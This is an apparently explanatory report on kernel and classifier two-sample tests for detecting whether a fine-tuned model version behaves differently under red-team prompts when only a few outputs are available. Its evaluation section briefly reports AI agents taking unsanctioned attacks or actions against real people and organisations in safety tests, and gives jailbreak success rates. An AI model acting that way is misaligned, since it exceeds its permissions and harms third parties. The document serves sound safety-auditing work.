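# Kernel and Classifier Two-Sample Tests for Detecting Behavioural Differences Between Model Versions from Few Samples

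## The testing problem: two model versions and a small set of outputs

A two-sample test is a statistical procedure for deciding whether two sets of observations came from the same distribution. Two families of test can handle observations as complicated as text. Kernel tests compare the samples using a similarity score for every pair of observations. Classifier tests train a model to tell the samples apart and check whether it does better than guessing. When observations are scarce, the evidence suggests that kernel tests miss fewer real differences, but only if the kernel is well chosen or adaptive, no data is set aside for training, and both model versions receive the same prompts.

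Suppose a developer has fine-tuned a chatbot and wants to know whether the update changed its behaviour under attack. The developer has a set of red-team prompts. A red team is a group of people who probe a system for weak points and ways to abuse it (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The developer gives the same prompts to the old and new versions and collects one output per prompt from each, for a total of between 20 and 100 outputs per version, say 50. Most outputs are refusals, some are half-answers, and a few may be harmful.

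*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem for a company that keeps fine-tuning a model it has already evaluated and for a regulator that certified a model and can now reach it only through an API. Comparisons of real model versions can reach different conclusions. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Both findings can be true because the two organisations measured different things.

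Using the same prompts for both versions keeps differences between the prompts from being mistaken for differences between the models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that comparing two attack success rates (the share of attacks that work) is meaningless if the quantities they estimate are not relevant to the claim. If the old version was tested on last year's attacks and the new one on this year's, the difference between the rates reflects changes in both the model and the attacks.

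### Two ways to be wrong

The null hypothesis is that the two distributions are equal, meaning that on these prompts the old and new versions produce any given output with the same probability. A test computes one number from the samples, called the statistic, which is larger when the samples look more different. If the statistic exceeds a threshold, the test rejects the null hypothesis.

A Type I error is a false alarm, where the test reports a change when there is none. The tester sets the maximum false alarm rate, called the level, in advance, usually at 5%. A Type II error is a miss, where the versions differ but the test fails to reject the hypothesis that they are the same. Power is the probability of detecting a particular difference, or one minus the probability of missing it. The same test can have power near 100% against a version that has stopped refusing altogether and barely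 above 5% against one that complies slightly more often.

The p-value is the probability of getting a statistic at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. The test rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is at or below the significance level. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests for GAN Evaluation and Causal Discovery*, warn that the p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. A p-value of 0.4 from 50 outputs per version may only mean that the test had little power, so it does not show that the update is harmless.

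Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, give a construction that defeats every two-sample test. Suppose we collect 2,500 outputs from the old model, and the "new model" is a program that picks one of them at random each time. The program is a different source from the old model, but 50 picks contain no repeat about six times in ten, and 50 picks without a repeat have exactly the same distribution as 50 fresh outputs from the old model. With more picks, a test could detect the difference, but a longer list would hide it again. So no test is guaranteed a given power at a fixed sample size without some assumption about what kind of difference to expect.

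### Setting the threshold by shuffling

False alarms are easier to control. The permutation test does it for almost any statistic, and for the simplest case, where the outputs are independent of one another, it runs as follows:

1. Compute the statistic on the real samples. It could be the gap in average output length, or the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the distance that kernel tests use.
2. Pool all 100 outputs and deal them at random into two groups of 50, ignoring which version wrote which.
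3. Recompute the statistic on the shuffled groups. Repeat the shuffle, say, 999 times.
4. Count the shuffled statistics that are at least as large as the real one. The p-value is that count plus one, divided by the number of shuffles plus one.

If the null hypothesis holds and the outputs are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint probability unchanged, then the real labelling is equivalent to another random labelling. Its statistic is equally likely to sit at any rank among the 1,000, so it lands in the top 50 at most 5% of the time. This bound holds for any sample size and, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) sets out, for any statistic that the tester fixes before looking at the data. Error bars from the central limit theorem lack this guarantee. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that these error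 bars are usually far too narrow on evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points.

The "plus one" counts the real labelling among the possible ones. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, calculated the effect of omitting it. With only 20 shuffles and a nominal level of 5%, their formula gives a true false-alarm rate of 2 in 21, nearly double the nominal level. With 1,000 shuffles the effect is slight. Cha, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *More Permutations Do Not Always Increase Power*, proved that adding a shuffle can lower the test's power. They recommend choosing a number of shuffles, B, for which B + 1 times the level is a whole number, such as 999 rather than 1,000 at the 5% level. Going from 999 to 1,000 at that level lowers power by less than 0.3 of a percentage point, but each further shuffle lowers it a little more until the next suitable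 number, 1,019.

Exchangeability is a bigger concern than either of these. The permutation test tests whether the two samples are exchangeable, and a change of model is only one way to violate that. If the developer sampled the old version in May at one temperature setting and the new version in November at another, a rejection correctly indicates that the samples differ, but the change of model may not be the cause.

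Free shuffling is also invalid under the same-prompts design, because the two outputs for each prompt share that prompt. Labels should instead be shuffled within prompts, with a coin toss for each prompt deciding whether its two outputs swap labels. If the versions behave identically on every prompt, each pattern of swaps is equally likely and the false-alarm guarantee holds again. Shuffling all 100 outputs freely would usually also reduce the test's power, since variation between prompts would obscure variation between versions.

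### Samples too small to reject anything

With very few outputs, a permutation test can have a correct false-alarm rate and still be unable to reject. Suppose each version contributes 3 outputs, all to the same prompt. There are 20 ways to choose which 3 of the 6 are labelled "old". Most two-sample statistics, including MMD, keep the same value when the two groups' labels are swapped, so every labelling shares its value with at least one other. The p-value therefore cannot fall below 2/20, or 0.10, and the test cannot reject at the 5% level however much the versions differ.

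| Outputs per version | Relabellings | Smallest p-value, swap-symmetric statistic |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.002 |

With 4 outputs per version, a test can only just reject at the 5% level. The real labelling and its mirror image must rank above all 68 others, because ranking second gives a p-value of 4/70, or 0.057. A directional statistic, such as "how much more toxic is the new version", has no mirror image, so its smallest possible p-value is 1/70, which is still too high to reject at the 1% level. In a simulation with 4 observations per group and a large shift between the groups, *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea* (2019) reports power of 0.97 at the 5% level and exactly zero at the 1% level.

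Shuffling labels only within prompts allows fewer relabellings, because each matched prompt can be labelled in just two ways. Five matched prompts give 2^5 = 32 relabellings, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/32 (0.0625), and the developer needs at least six prompts to reject at the 5% level.

With 20 outputs per version, free shuffling allows about 138 billion relabellings, so the smallest possible p-value is no longer a practical limit. Low power is still a severe problem. Cha and colleagues give an example that fits the running situation well if each version gets independent prompts and each output gets a yes-or-no verdict. The old version never complies with a harmful request, and the new one complies 16% of the time. With 15 outputs per version, the test on the count of harmful outputs rejects only if the new version complies at least 4 times, and its power is 0.21. With 25 per version,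 the power is 0.37. The same formula gives about 0.92 at 50. If the new version complies only 2% of the time, the power is about 0.05 even with 100 outputs per version.

Richer data does not guarantee enough power to detect a difference. *A nonparametric two-sample test using a parametric integral probability metric* (2026) compared several tests on numerical data with 10 to 50 observations in total. All of them had such low power that the experimenters had to adjust their simulations before they could compare the methods. Still, a test on full text uses more information than a yes-or-no count, so it might detect a change that never shows up among a handful of harmful outputs. It might equally detect a change in tone that doesn't matter for safety.

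### What "classifier-based" can mean

People use the phrase "classifier-based" for three procedures with very different appetites for data.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab describe the standard way to run a classifier two-sample test (C2ST), which is to label the outputs by source, shuffle them, train a classifier on one part, and measure its accuracy on the rest. If the versions are identical, held-out accuracy should stay near one half. Because the outputs used for training cannot also be used for testing, an even split of 50 outputs per version leaves 25 per version for the test.

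A harm classifier is a different tool, trained earlier on other data to rate a single text for toxicity or danger. In the running example, it gives each output a harm score, and a two-sample test can then compare the 50 old scores with the 50 new ones without using any outputs for training. Richter and colleagues use a hybrid method. They score each output with Perspective API, an existing toxicity scorer, and then train a small neural network on the scores from earlier batches to improve the test on later ones. Their method needed hundreds of prompts to detect changed models.

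The remaining procedure uses a judge model, a language model that reads two outputs in random order and guesses which came from the new version. The test compares the judge's accuracy over many pairs with the 50% expected by chance. The judge also needs no training on the samples, as long as its instructions contain no labelled examples from them. If a tester adds ten labelled outputs to show the judge what to look for, those ten can no longer be used for testing, like the training samples in a C2ST.

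Of the classifier-based methods, only the C2ST reserves part of the sample for training by design, and it is the right one to compare with kernel tests. A finding that "classifiers beat MMD" means little unless the reader knows which classifier method the experimenter used.

### Why red-team samples stay small

A developer can sometimes avoid the small-sample problem by collecting more prompts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, draws on 8.5 million red-teaming conversations, and small-sample power is not a concern at that scale. But much of the work that matters most for safety cannot be scaled up this way.

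The need for skilled people is one limit on how many outputs can be collected. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), AISI's red team took about six hours to get hacking tips from a new version of ChatGPT. The effort has been rising, and for certain kinds of request AISI found a 40-fold difference in the expert time needed to break two models released six months apart. A working attack can produce many outputs quickly, but they all probe one weakness, so treating them as independent observations would overstate the evidence. Experts may also have to read the results. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, recommend that cyber specialists judge whether what a coding agent built is dangerous.

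Long agent runs also cost money. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that running one agent through GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks, can cost up to $2,829. It estimates that repeating a $40,000 sweep of agent benchmarks eight times, to get statistically credible results, would cost about $320,000. AISI's *Optimal stopping* notes that some frontier evaluations need hundreds of millions of tokens, and that teams can afford fewer runs as each run gets more expensive. In one cybersecurity challenge that AISI ran 122 times, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 runs. Those 122 runs covered several models, so comparing any two of them would involve at most a few dozen runs of each.

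Harmful outputs can also be so rare that a sample considered large by red-team standards contains almost none. In Gray Swan's November 2026 results, a single attempt had a 5.7% chance of breaking the chemical-weapons safeguards on Google's Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. On the 1,849 cyber-misuse prompts that Oathout and colleagues report, the two best models produced a violation less than 1% of the time. If a model has a 1% harm rate, a sample of 50 outputs will contain no harmful output about 60% of the time. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that it takes 299 prompts to reduce the chance of such a falsely clean result to below 5%.

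### What would settle the comparison

A fair comparison between a kernel test and a classifier test gives both the same Type I error rate and the same total number of outputs. The error rates must match because any test can detect more changes by raising more false alarms. Outputs used to train the classifier count toward its total. Under these conditions, the better test is the one with the lower Type II error rate.

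Data used to choose a kernel also counts toward the sample a kernel test needs. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026) gives its classifier tests the same sample as the other methods and lets them train on half of it. The exceptions are kernel tests labelled "oracle", which choose their kernel using an additional sample as large as the original. Better results from an oracle test would not help a developer who has only 50 outputs per version. Pretrained components do not add to the sample count if nobody tuned them on the two samples. Because of the construction by Gretton and colleagues, any test result has to come with a description of the differences it covers.

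## How a kernel two-sample test works

A kernel test starts with a score of how similar two outputs are. If the old and new versions behave the same, an old output should resemble a new output about as much as two old outputs resemble each other. If each version's outputs resemble one another more than they resemble the other version's, the two output distributions differ. The maximum mean discrepancy expresses this comparison as one number.

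### From similarity scores to a distance

A kernel is a function k(x, y) that scores the similarity of two observations. It must equal the inner product of φ(x) and φ(y) for some feature map φ, which turns each observation into a vector (possibly with infinitely many entries). The test needs only the values of k, so the tester never has to compute φ.

Let P be the distribution of the old version's outputs and Q that of the new version's. The average of φ(x) over everything the old version might output is a single vector, the mean embedding of P, written μP. The MMD is the distance between μP and μQ. Gretton and colleagues expand its square:

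MMD² = ⟨μP, μP⟩ + ⟨μQ, μQ⟩ − 2⟨μP, μQ⟩

An inner product of two averages is the average of the inner products, and each of those is a kernel value. So the first term is the average similarity between two independent outputs of the old version, and the other terms work the same way:

MMD² = (average similarity within P) + (average similarity within Q) − 2 × (average similarity between P and Q)

To estimate MMD² from samples, the tester averages k over the observed pairs. The usual estimator leaves out pairs of an output with itself, because an output is always maximally similar to itself and these pairs would inflate the two "within" terms. Leaving them out makes the estimator unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions it averages to the true MMD². Although MMD² is a squared distance, its estimate can be negative. This happens often when the two versions are the same, because the estimates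 then scatter around zero.

### An example by hand

Suppose a developer collects four outputs from each version, all independent, and labels each one "refuse" or "comply". Version A gives three refusals and one compliance, and version B gives one refusal and three compliances. The kernel is 1 when two labels match and 0 otherwise.

Version A has 6 pairs of distinct outputs, and 3 of them match (the pairs among the three refusals), so the average similarity within A is 0.5. By symmetry it is also 0.5 within B. There are 16 pairs with one output from each version. Three of these are refusal with refusal and three are compliance with compliance, so the average is 6/16, or 0.375. That gives

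MMD² = 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.375 = 0.25

To judge whether 0.25 is large, we compare it with the values we get by shuffling the group labels. For each of the 70 possible relabellings, the statistic depends only on how many of the four refusals end up in group A.

| Refusals in group A | Relabellings | MMD² |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 16 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 36 | −0.33 |
| 1 | 16 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |

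Of the 70 relabellings, 34 give a value of at least 0.25, so the p-value is 34/70, or about 0.49. With only four outputs each, a split of three to one against one to three is almost no evidence that A and B differ. If A had refused every time and B had complied every time, the p-value would have been 2/70, the smallest possible value.

In this example, the feature map sends "refuse" to the vector (1, 0) and "comply" to (0, 1), so the mean embedding of a sample is the share of each label in it: (0.75, 0.25) for A and (0.25, 0.75) for B. The squared distance between the two mean embeddings is 0.5, which is what the estimate would have been if it had included the self-pairs.

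### The largest gap in means

The name "maximum mean discrepancy" comes from an equivalent definition. If a function f assigns a number to every output, its average under P may differ from its average under Q. The MMD is the largest such difference over all functions in a certain set.

Without some restriction, f could assign +1 to every old output in the sample and −1 to every new one, so any two samples of distinct texts would look completely separate. The set therefore contains only functions whose norm, in the function space defined by the kernel, is at most one. This forces f to be smooth, meaning that it gives nearly the same number to two outputs with nearly the same feature vector.

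The function that attains the maximum is called the witness function. Up to scaling, its value at an output t is the average similarity of t to the old version's outputs minus the average similarity of t to the new version's. In the example, this difference is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 at "refuse" and −0.5 at "comply". If the test rejects the null hypothesis, a developer using a kernel on full texts could sort the outputs by witness value and read the highest and lowest to see what changed.

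Gretton and colleagues plot the witness function for a Gaussian and a Laplace distribution with the same mean and variance. The function is negative at the centre and in the tails, where the Laplace density is higher, and positive in between. Comparing their means or variances would not distinguish the two distributions.

### Characteristic kernels and what they guarantee

A kernel is characteristic if different distributions always have different mean embeddings, so that MMD is zero only when P equals Q. Gaussian, inverse multiquadric and Matérn kernels have this property, as *Data Fusion with Distributional Equivalence Test-then-pool* (2026) notes. A polynomial kernel of degree two lacks it because it captures only means and variances, so its MMD between the Gaussian and the Laplace distribution above is zero.

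The label-match kernel has the same weakness when the outputs are texts. If the new version refuses as often as the old one but now insults the user while refusing, the MMD stays at zero however many outputs the developer collects.

With a characteristic kernel, the test will eventually detect any fixed difference between the true distributions as the sample grows. This guarantee is not enough reason to always use one, because it doesn't limit how large the sample must be. The MMD between the true distributions can be positive after a real change and still be far too small to stand out from the noise in 50 outputs.

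On small samples, a kernel that isn't characteristic can do better than one that is. Biggs, Schrab and Gretton (2023), in *MMD-FUSE*, point out that kernels which ignore unimportant features can have more power than characteristic ones, which may give those features too much weight. Cui, Li and Song (2025), in *Kernel Two-Sample Testing via Directional Components Analysis*, give a reason. MMD² is a sum of squared differences along many directions in feature space. A finite sample gives fairly good estimates for the leading directions, but the rest add mostly noise. Their test keeps only the leading directions, so it may miss a difference confined to the others. With 50 outputs, a developer who mainly cares whether the new version complies more often may be better off with a kernel that responds to compliance and little else, even though it can never detect the insults.

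### Where the threshold comes from

The threshold could in principle be derived from the distribution of MMD² when the versions are identical, but that distribution is awkward to work with. Shekhar, Kim and Ramdas (2022), in *A permutation-free kernel two-sample test*, explain that its limiting form is an infinite weighted sum of chi-squared variables, with weights that depend on the unknown P.

Gretton and colleagues proved bounds that hold for any P, but the resulting tests are very conservative. For a kernel with values between 0 and 1 and 50 outputs per version, one of their tests rejects at the 5% level only if the estimated MMD, including self-pairs, reaches about 0.69. With the label-match kernel, the observed compliance rates would have to differ by about 49 percentage points. A permutation test on the same statistic can detect much smaller differences. If the old version never complies,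 the permutation test rejects once the new version complies 6 times in 50, a gap of 12 points.

Matched prompts need a small change to the statistic. Schrab, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *MMD Aggregated Two-Sample Test*, describe a form of MMD² that suits them. Let xᵢ and yᵢ be the old and new outputs for prompt i, and for two different prompts i and j define

H(i, j) = k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − k(xᵢ, yⱼ) − k(xⱼ, yᵢ)

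The estimate of MMD² is the average of H over all pairs of different prompts. It leaves out comparisons between the two versions' answers to the same prompt, which tend to be alike because of the prompt and would make the versions look closer than they are. When outputs are shuffled within prompts, H(i, j) changes sign if exactly one of the two prompts has its outputs swapped. Statisticians call this sign-flipping a wild bootstrap, and Schrab and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to swapping the outputs.

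Some newer tests avoid shuffling by changing the statistic so that it follows a normal distribution when the versions are the same. The cross-MMD of Shekhar and colleagues splits each sample in two, uses only the similarities between one half and the other, and divides by an estimated standard deviation. It runs hundreds of times faster than the permutation test but loses a factor of about √2 in power. Chatterjee and Ramdas (2025), in *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test*, avoid the split by comparing each new pair of observations with the average of all earlier pairs. They report only a minor loss of power, though the permutation test was the most powerful in their comparison.

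With 50 outputs per version, there is little reason to accept either loss, because the tester computes the 100 by 100 table of similarities once and each shuffle adds up the same numbers in a different way. The permutation threshold is also valid at any sample size, whereas the normal threshold is an approximation for large samples.

### What power depends on

When the versions do differ, the estimate of MMD² is approximately normal for large samples, and this gives a formula for power. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, write it as

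power ≈ Φ( √n · MMD²/σ − r/(√n · σ) )

Here n is the number of outputs per version, Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, σ/√n is the standard deviation of the estimate, and r is the threshold that n times the estimate must exceed. As n grows, the first term grows and the second shrinks, so with enough data the test's power depends mainly on the ratio MMD²/σ.

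The developer can't change P or Q, and has often collected as many outputs as the budget allows, but can still choose the kernel, which determines both MMD² and σ. A larger MMD² isn't enough to increase power, because σ may grow with it. Multiplying the kernel by ten, for example, multiplies both by ten and leaves the power unchanged. A good kernel makes the difference between the versions large compared with the variation from one output to the next.

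We can check the formula on a case from the previous section, where the old version never complies and the new one complies 16% of the time. With the label-match kernel, MMD² is 0.051 and σ is 0.235, a ratio of 0.22. For 50 outputs per version the first term is 1.54 and the second is 0.50, so the predicted power is Φ(1.04), or 0.85. The exact power of the permutation test, counting every relabelling, is 0.83. (The simple count of harmful outputs reached 0.92 because it tested only for an increase in harm. MMD² is large for a change in either direction.)

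For 25 outputs per version, the formula predicts a power of 0.65, but the exact power is 0.20. Part of the gap arises because the number of compliances must be a whole number, and five in 25 give a p-value of 0.0502, which just misses the threshold. Because the formula can be this far off, it is better suited to choosing between kernels than to predicting the power of a small test.

### Bandwidth and the median heuristic

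The most common kernel for vectors is the Gaussian:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2γ²)

The bandwidth γ sets the distance over which two points count as similar. Two points a distance γ apart have a similarity of 0.61, which falls to 0.01 at three times that distance. If γ is far too small, every output is similar only to itself and all the averages are close to zero. If γ is far too large, every pair scores close to 1 and the scores retain almost none of the data's finer structure.

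The median heuristic sets γ to the median distance between points in the pooled sample, which is a reasonable default and needs no tuning. The test keeps its false-alarm guarantee even though the kernel depends on the data. Biggs and colleagues explain that the median is computed without knowing which version produced which output, so it is the same for every shuffle. The same argument covers anything else the tester learns from the pooled outputs without using the labels.

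The median heuristic gives a valid test, but a weak one when the difference lies at a finer scale than the typical distance between points. Biggs and colleagues test this with data in four tight clusters at the corners of a square with sides of length 40. The only difference between the two samples is that one cluster is slightly wider or narrower in one of them. Most pairs of points belong to different clusters, so the median distance is about 40, while the difference lies at a distance of about 1. With γ = 40, points at distances 1 and 2 have almost identical similarities, 0.9997 and 0.9988. With γ = 1, the similarities are 0.61 and 0.14. In their experiments, the tests with the median bandwidth had very little power. *Learning Kernel Tests Without Data Splitting* (2020) uses a similar dataset, called Blobs, in which the main variation in the data is unrelated to the difference between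 the samples.

Red-team outputs could easily have this shape. An answer about malware and an answer about poisons are far apart whichever version wrote them, while a firm refusal and a half-refusal to the same prompt may be close together. The median distance would then mostly reflect how varied the prompts are. Giving both versions the same prompts doesn't fix this, because the bandwidth is still computed from distances across all the prompts.

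The median can also be too small. Schrab and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a bandwidth larger than the median often gives more power on high-dimensional data. So no simple correction, such as always halving the median, will work.

### Using many kernels at once

If the right bandwidth is unknown, one can try several. Running ten tests at the 5% level, one per bandwidth, and reporting a difference if any of them rejects gives an overall false alarm rate above 5%. The standard fix, the Bonferroni correction, is to run each test at the 0.5% level. This is stricter than necessary, because neighbouring bandwidths give similar statistics and tend to raise false alarms on the same shuffles.

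MMDAgg, the test that Schrab and colleagues propose, measures that overlap and corrects only as much as it has to. With their recommended settings it works as follows:

1. Choose ten bandwidths, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from half the smallest distance between outputs to twice the largest (with safeguards against very small distances).
2. For each bandwidth, compute MMD² on the real samples and on 2,000 shuffles. The shuffles give a threshold for that bandwidth at any level one likes.
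3. Draw another 2,000 shuffles. For a trial level, count the share of these shuffles in which at least one bandwidth exceeds its threshold. Search for the most lenient level at which this share is no more than 5%.
4. Report a difference if, on the real samples, any bandwidth exceeds its threshold at that level.

Step 3 would let each test run at the full 5% level if all ten bandwidths behaved identically, and near the Bonferroni level if they had nothing in common. The procedure uses every output in every step, and Schrab and colleagues prove that its false-alarm rate stays below the chosen level at any sample size. They also prove that if a single bandwidth has high power at its corrected level, the whole test does too, however poor the other bandwidths are.

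The recommended range in step 1 uses only the distances between old and new outputs, which change when the labels change. Taking the distances from the pooled sample instead keeps the guarantee exact, by the same reasoning that justifies the median.

MMD-FUSE, from Biggs and colleagues, combines the kernels before testing, so that there is only one statistic and one threshold. It takes a collection of Gaussian and Laplace kernels with bandwidths from the pooled distances and computes MMD² for each. It then divides each value by the root-mean-square size of that kernel's similarities, because otherwise kernels with different bandwidths would be on very different scales. Finally it merges the results with a soft maximum:

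(1/λ) · log( average over kernels of exp(λ × normalised MMD²) )

This expression is close to the largest value in the collection when λ is large and close to the average when λ is small. The tester recomputes it for each shuffle and rejects the null hypothesis if the value from the unshuffled data is in the top 5%.

Taking the plain maximum would keep the false-alarm rate correct, since the shuffled statistics would be maxima too, but the test would lose power if the set of kernels were rich enough. Some kernel would then separate almost any two groups of outputs, including randomly shuffled ones, so the real value would no longer stand out. The soft maximum limits this effect. Biggs and colleagues prove a condition for high power in which a collection of r kernels adds at most log r to the required signal. For 20 kernels that is about 3, the same as the term for running the test at the 5%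 level, and it is smaller when many of the kernels pick up the difference.

Adaptive tests of this kind are still limited by the kernels in their collection. If every kernel measures distance in a space where a refusal and a compliance with the same prompt are close together, changing the bandwidth will not help much. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* also notes that power depends strongly on how the data are represented as well as on the kernel.

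### Training a kernel for power

Gaussian kernels also treat every region of the space alike. Liu and colleagues illustrate this limitation with their own version of the Blob data, in which both samples have nine clusters in the same places. The clusters are all round in one sample, but in the other each is stretched differently, so no single bandwidth suits all nine.

Their answer is a deep kernel, which passes the data through a neural network before comparing them:

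k(x, y) = [(1 − ε) · κ(φ(x), φ(y)) + ε] · q(x, y)

Here φ is the trained network, κ is a Gaussian kernel on the features it produces, and q is a Gaussian kernel on the original data. The small constant ε keeps the kernel characteristic even if training goes badly. The tester first trains the network on one part of the data to maximise an estimate of MMD²/σ, the ratio from the power formula, then freezes the kernel and runs an ordinary permutation test on the rest of the data.

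The split is necessary because the training uses the labels. A kernel tuned to separate these particular old outputs from these particular new ones will separate them to some extent even if the versions are identical, and *Meta Two-Sample Testing* (2021) warns that testing on the same data would reject far too often. Retraining the network after each shuffle would allow all the data to be used for both steps, but it would mean training the network a thousand times. *Learning Kernel Tests Without Data Splitting* proposes a method that needs less computation. It chooses the best weighted combination of simple kernels on all the data, then corrects the threshold to account for that choice. The correction works only with a simplified estimate of MMD² that ignores most pairs of outputs, and Schrab and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the test's power.

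The power formula gives a rough idea of how much splitting the data reduces power. Suppose a developer has 50 outputs per version and trains the kernel on half of them. The first term contains √n, so reducing n from 50 to 25 divides it by √2. To offset this, the trained kernel needs a ratio MMD²/σ about 41% higher than that of the best kernel available without training. To match that kernel's power, it needs an even higher ratio, because the second term grows when n falls.

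A 41% improvement is quite possible when the simple kernels are badly suited to the data, but 25 outputs per version may not be enough to find it. *Meta Two-Sample Testing* notes that with too few training examples the estimate of the ratio is poor and the kernel overfits. Liu and colleagues show that training finds the best kernel as the sample grows, but this does not guarantee a good kernel from so few outputs. Their analysis also suggests that smaller samples need a larger share of the data for training, which leaves a smaller share for the test when outputs are scarcest.

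A developer can avoid the split by training the kernel on other data, such as outputs from earlier pairs of versions, which leaves all 50 outputs for the test. But Liu and colleagues caution that this works only if the features learned for the other task also pick up the difference at hand, which is hard to know beforehand. A kernel trained to detect one kind of regression may have no power to detect another.

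## How a classifier two-sample test works and what it costs in samples

A classifier two-sample test takes the idea of a trained kernel further. Instead of learning how to measure similarity, it learns a rule for telling the two versions' outputs apart. With 50 outputs per version, the procedure of Lopez-Paz and Oquab runs as follows:

1. Label each old output 0 and each new output 1, and pool them.
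2. Shuffle the 100 labelled outputs and split them into a training part and a held-out part, say 50 and 50.
3. Train a binary classifier on the training part. For any output, it gives an estimated probability that the new version wrote it.
4. For each held-out output, predict "new" if that probability is above one half and "old" otherwise. The statistic is the share of correct predictions.
5. Compare that share with chance. If the versions are identical, no classifier can beat a coin on the held-out outputs, so the number of correct predictions follows a binomial distribution with probability one half. With 50 held-out outputs, the test rejects at the 5% level from 32 correct upwards.

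The tester can do anything with the training part, such as trying ten classifiers and keeping the one that does best in cross-validation. Poor training lowers the power of the test but can't raise its false-alarm rate. Most people will also find a result like "a classifier correctly identifies which version produced an output 70% of the time" easier to understand than a value of MMD².

With matched prompts, the split in step 2 should keep both answers to a prompt on the same side. Otherwise the classifier may train on the old version's answer about malware, learn to associate malware with the old version, and then mislabel the new version's answer to the same prompt. This pushes held-out accuracy below one half and can hide a real change. The threshold should come from swapping labels within each held-out prompt, as in a kernel test.

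### Accuracy, sample size and power

Let the classifier's true accuracy be ½ + ε, and let n be the number of held-out outputs, counting both versions. Lopez-Paz and Oquab approximate the power as

power ≈ Φ( (ε√n − z/2) / √(¼ − ε²) )

where z is 1.645 for a test at the 5% level. The formula combines two normal approximations. If the versions are identical, the measured accuracy varies around ½ with standard deviation 1/(2√n), so the test rejects above ½ + z/(2√n). If they differ, it varies around ½ + ε with standard deviation √(¼ − ε²)/√n.

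Power therefore rises with both the classifier's accuracy and the number of held-out outputs, but each output used for training leaves one fewer for the test. A flexible classifier can find subtle patterns but needs more training outputs, while a simple one needs fewer but may miss the difference.

If a red-team sample has 20 independent outputs per version and half of each is held out, the classifier is tested on 20 outputs. It must get at least 15 right to reach the 5% significance level, because random guessing gets 14 or more right 5.8% of the time. A classifier with a true accuracy of 70% gets at least 15 right about 42% of the time. (The formula gives 56% because it treats the count as continuous.) A classifier of the same accuracy that needed no training data could be tested on all 40 outputs, and would get the required 26 right about 81% of the time.

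| True accuracy | 20 per version, half held out (15 of 20) | 20 per version, all tested (26 of 40) | 50 per version, half held out (32 of 50) | 50 per version, all tested (59 of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 13% | 32% | 34% | 62% |
| 70% | 42% | 81% | 86% | 99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

With 20 outputs per version, the split test needs an accuracy of 80% to match what the unsplit test achieves at 70%.

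Even this comparison flatters the split test, because a classifier that has seen only 20 outputs is also a worse classifier. Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, use a formula that shows how much worse. It applies to Fisher's linear discriminant, a classifier that separates two Gaussian clouds with a flat boundary, when the tester already knows the clouds' shape:

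accuracy ≈ Φ( (Ψ/2) / √(1 + 2d/(mΨ²)) )

Here d is the number of features, m is the number of training outputs per version, and Ψ is the distance between the two means in units of the spread. Suppose the best possible boundary is right 70% of the time. With 10 training outputs per version, the discriminant is right about 62% of the time if there are 10 features and 57% if there are 50. The chance of getting at least 15 out of 20 right is 42% for the best boundary, but 17% for the discriminant with 10 features and 7% with 50. These figures are rough because the formula is a large-sample approximation, but a test with power near 7% would rarely detect the difference.

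The binomial threshold can also lose power when the classifier's mistakes fall mostly on one version. In the earlier example, the old version never complies and the new one complies 16% of the time, with 50 independent outputs from each. Suppose training finds the ideal rule, which predicts "new" for a compliance and "old" for a refusal. On 25 held-out outputs per version, this rule classifies all the old outputs correctly, but only the compliances among the new ones. Reaching the threshold of 32 correct therefore takes at least 7 compliances, which happens 9% of the time. If the tester sets the threshold by shuffling the held-out labels instead, 5 compliances are enough and the power is 37%. Comparing compliance counts requires no training, so it can use all 50 outputs per version, and its power is 92%.

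### Using the classifier's confidence

Accuracy weights a confident prediction and a near-guess equally. Suppose most outputs are stock refusals that both versions produce about equally often. The classifier can only guess which version produced each refusal, but every guess still counts as fully right or wrong. These guesses add noise that can hide the signal from the few outputs that do reveal a difference.

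Cheng and Cloninger (2019), in *Classification Logit Two-sample Testing by Neural Networks*, average the classifier's logits instead. The logit is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability that the new version wrote the output. Their statistic is the difference between the mean logits of the two versions' held-out outputs. A prediction near p = 0.5 has a logit close to zero, so it adds little to the mean. Shuffling the held-out labels to set the threshold takes very little computation, since the classifier has to score each output only once. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) also bases its test on the estimated probabilities.

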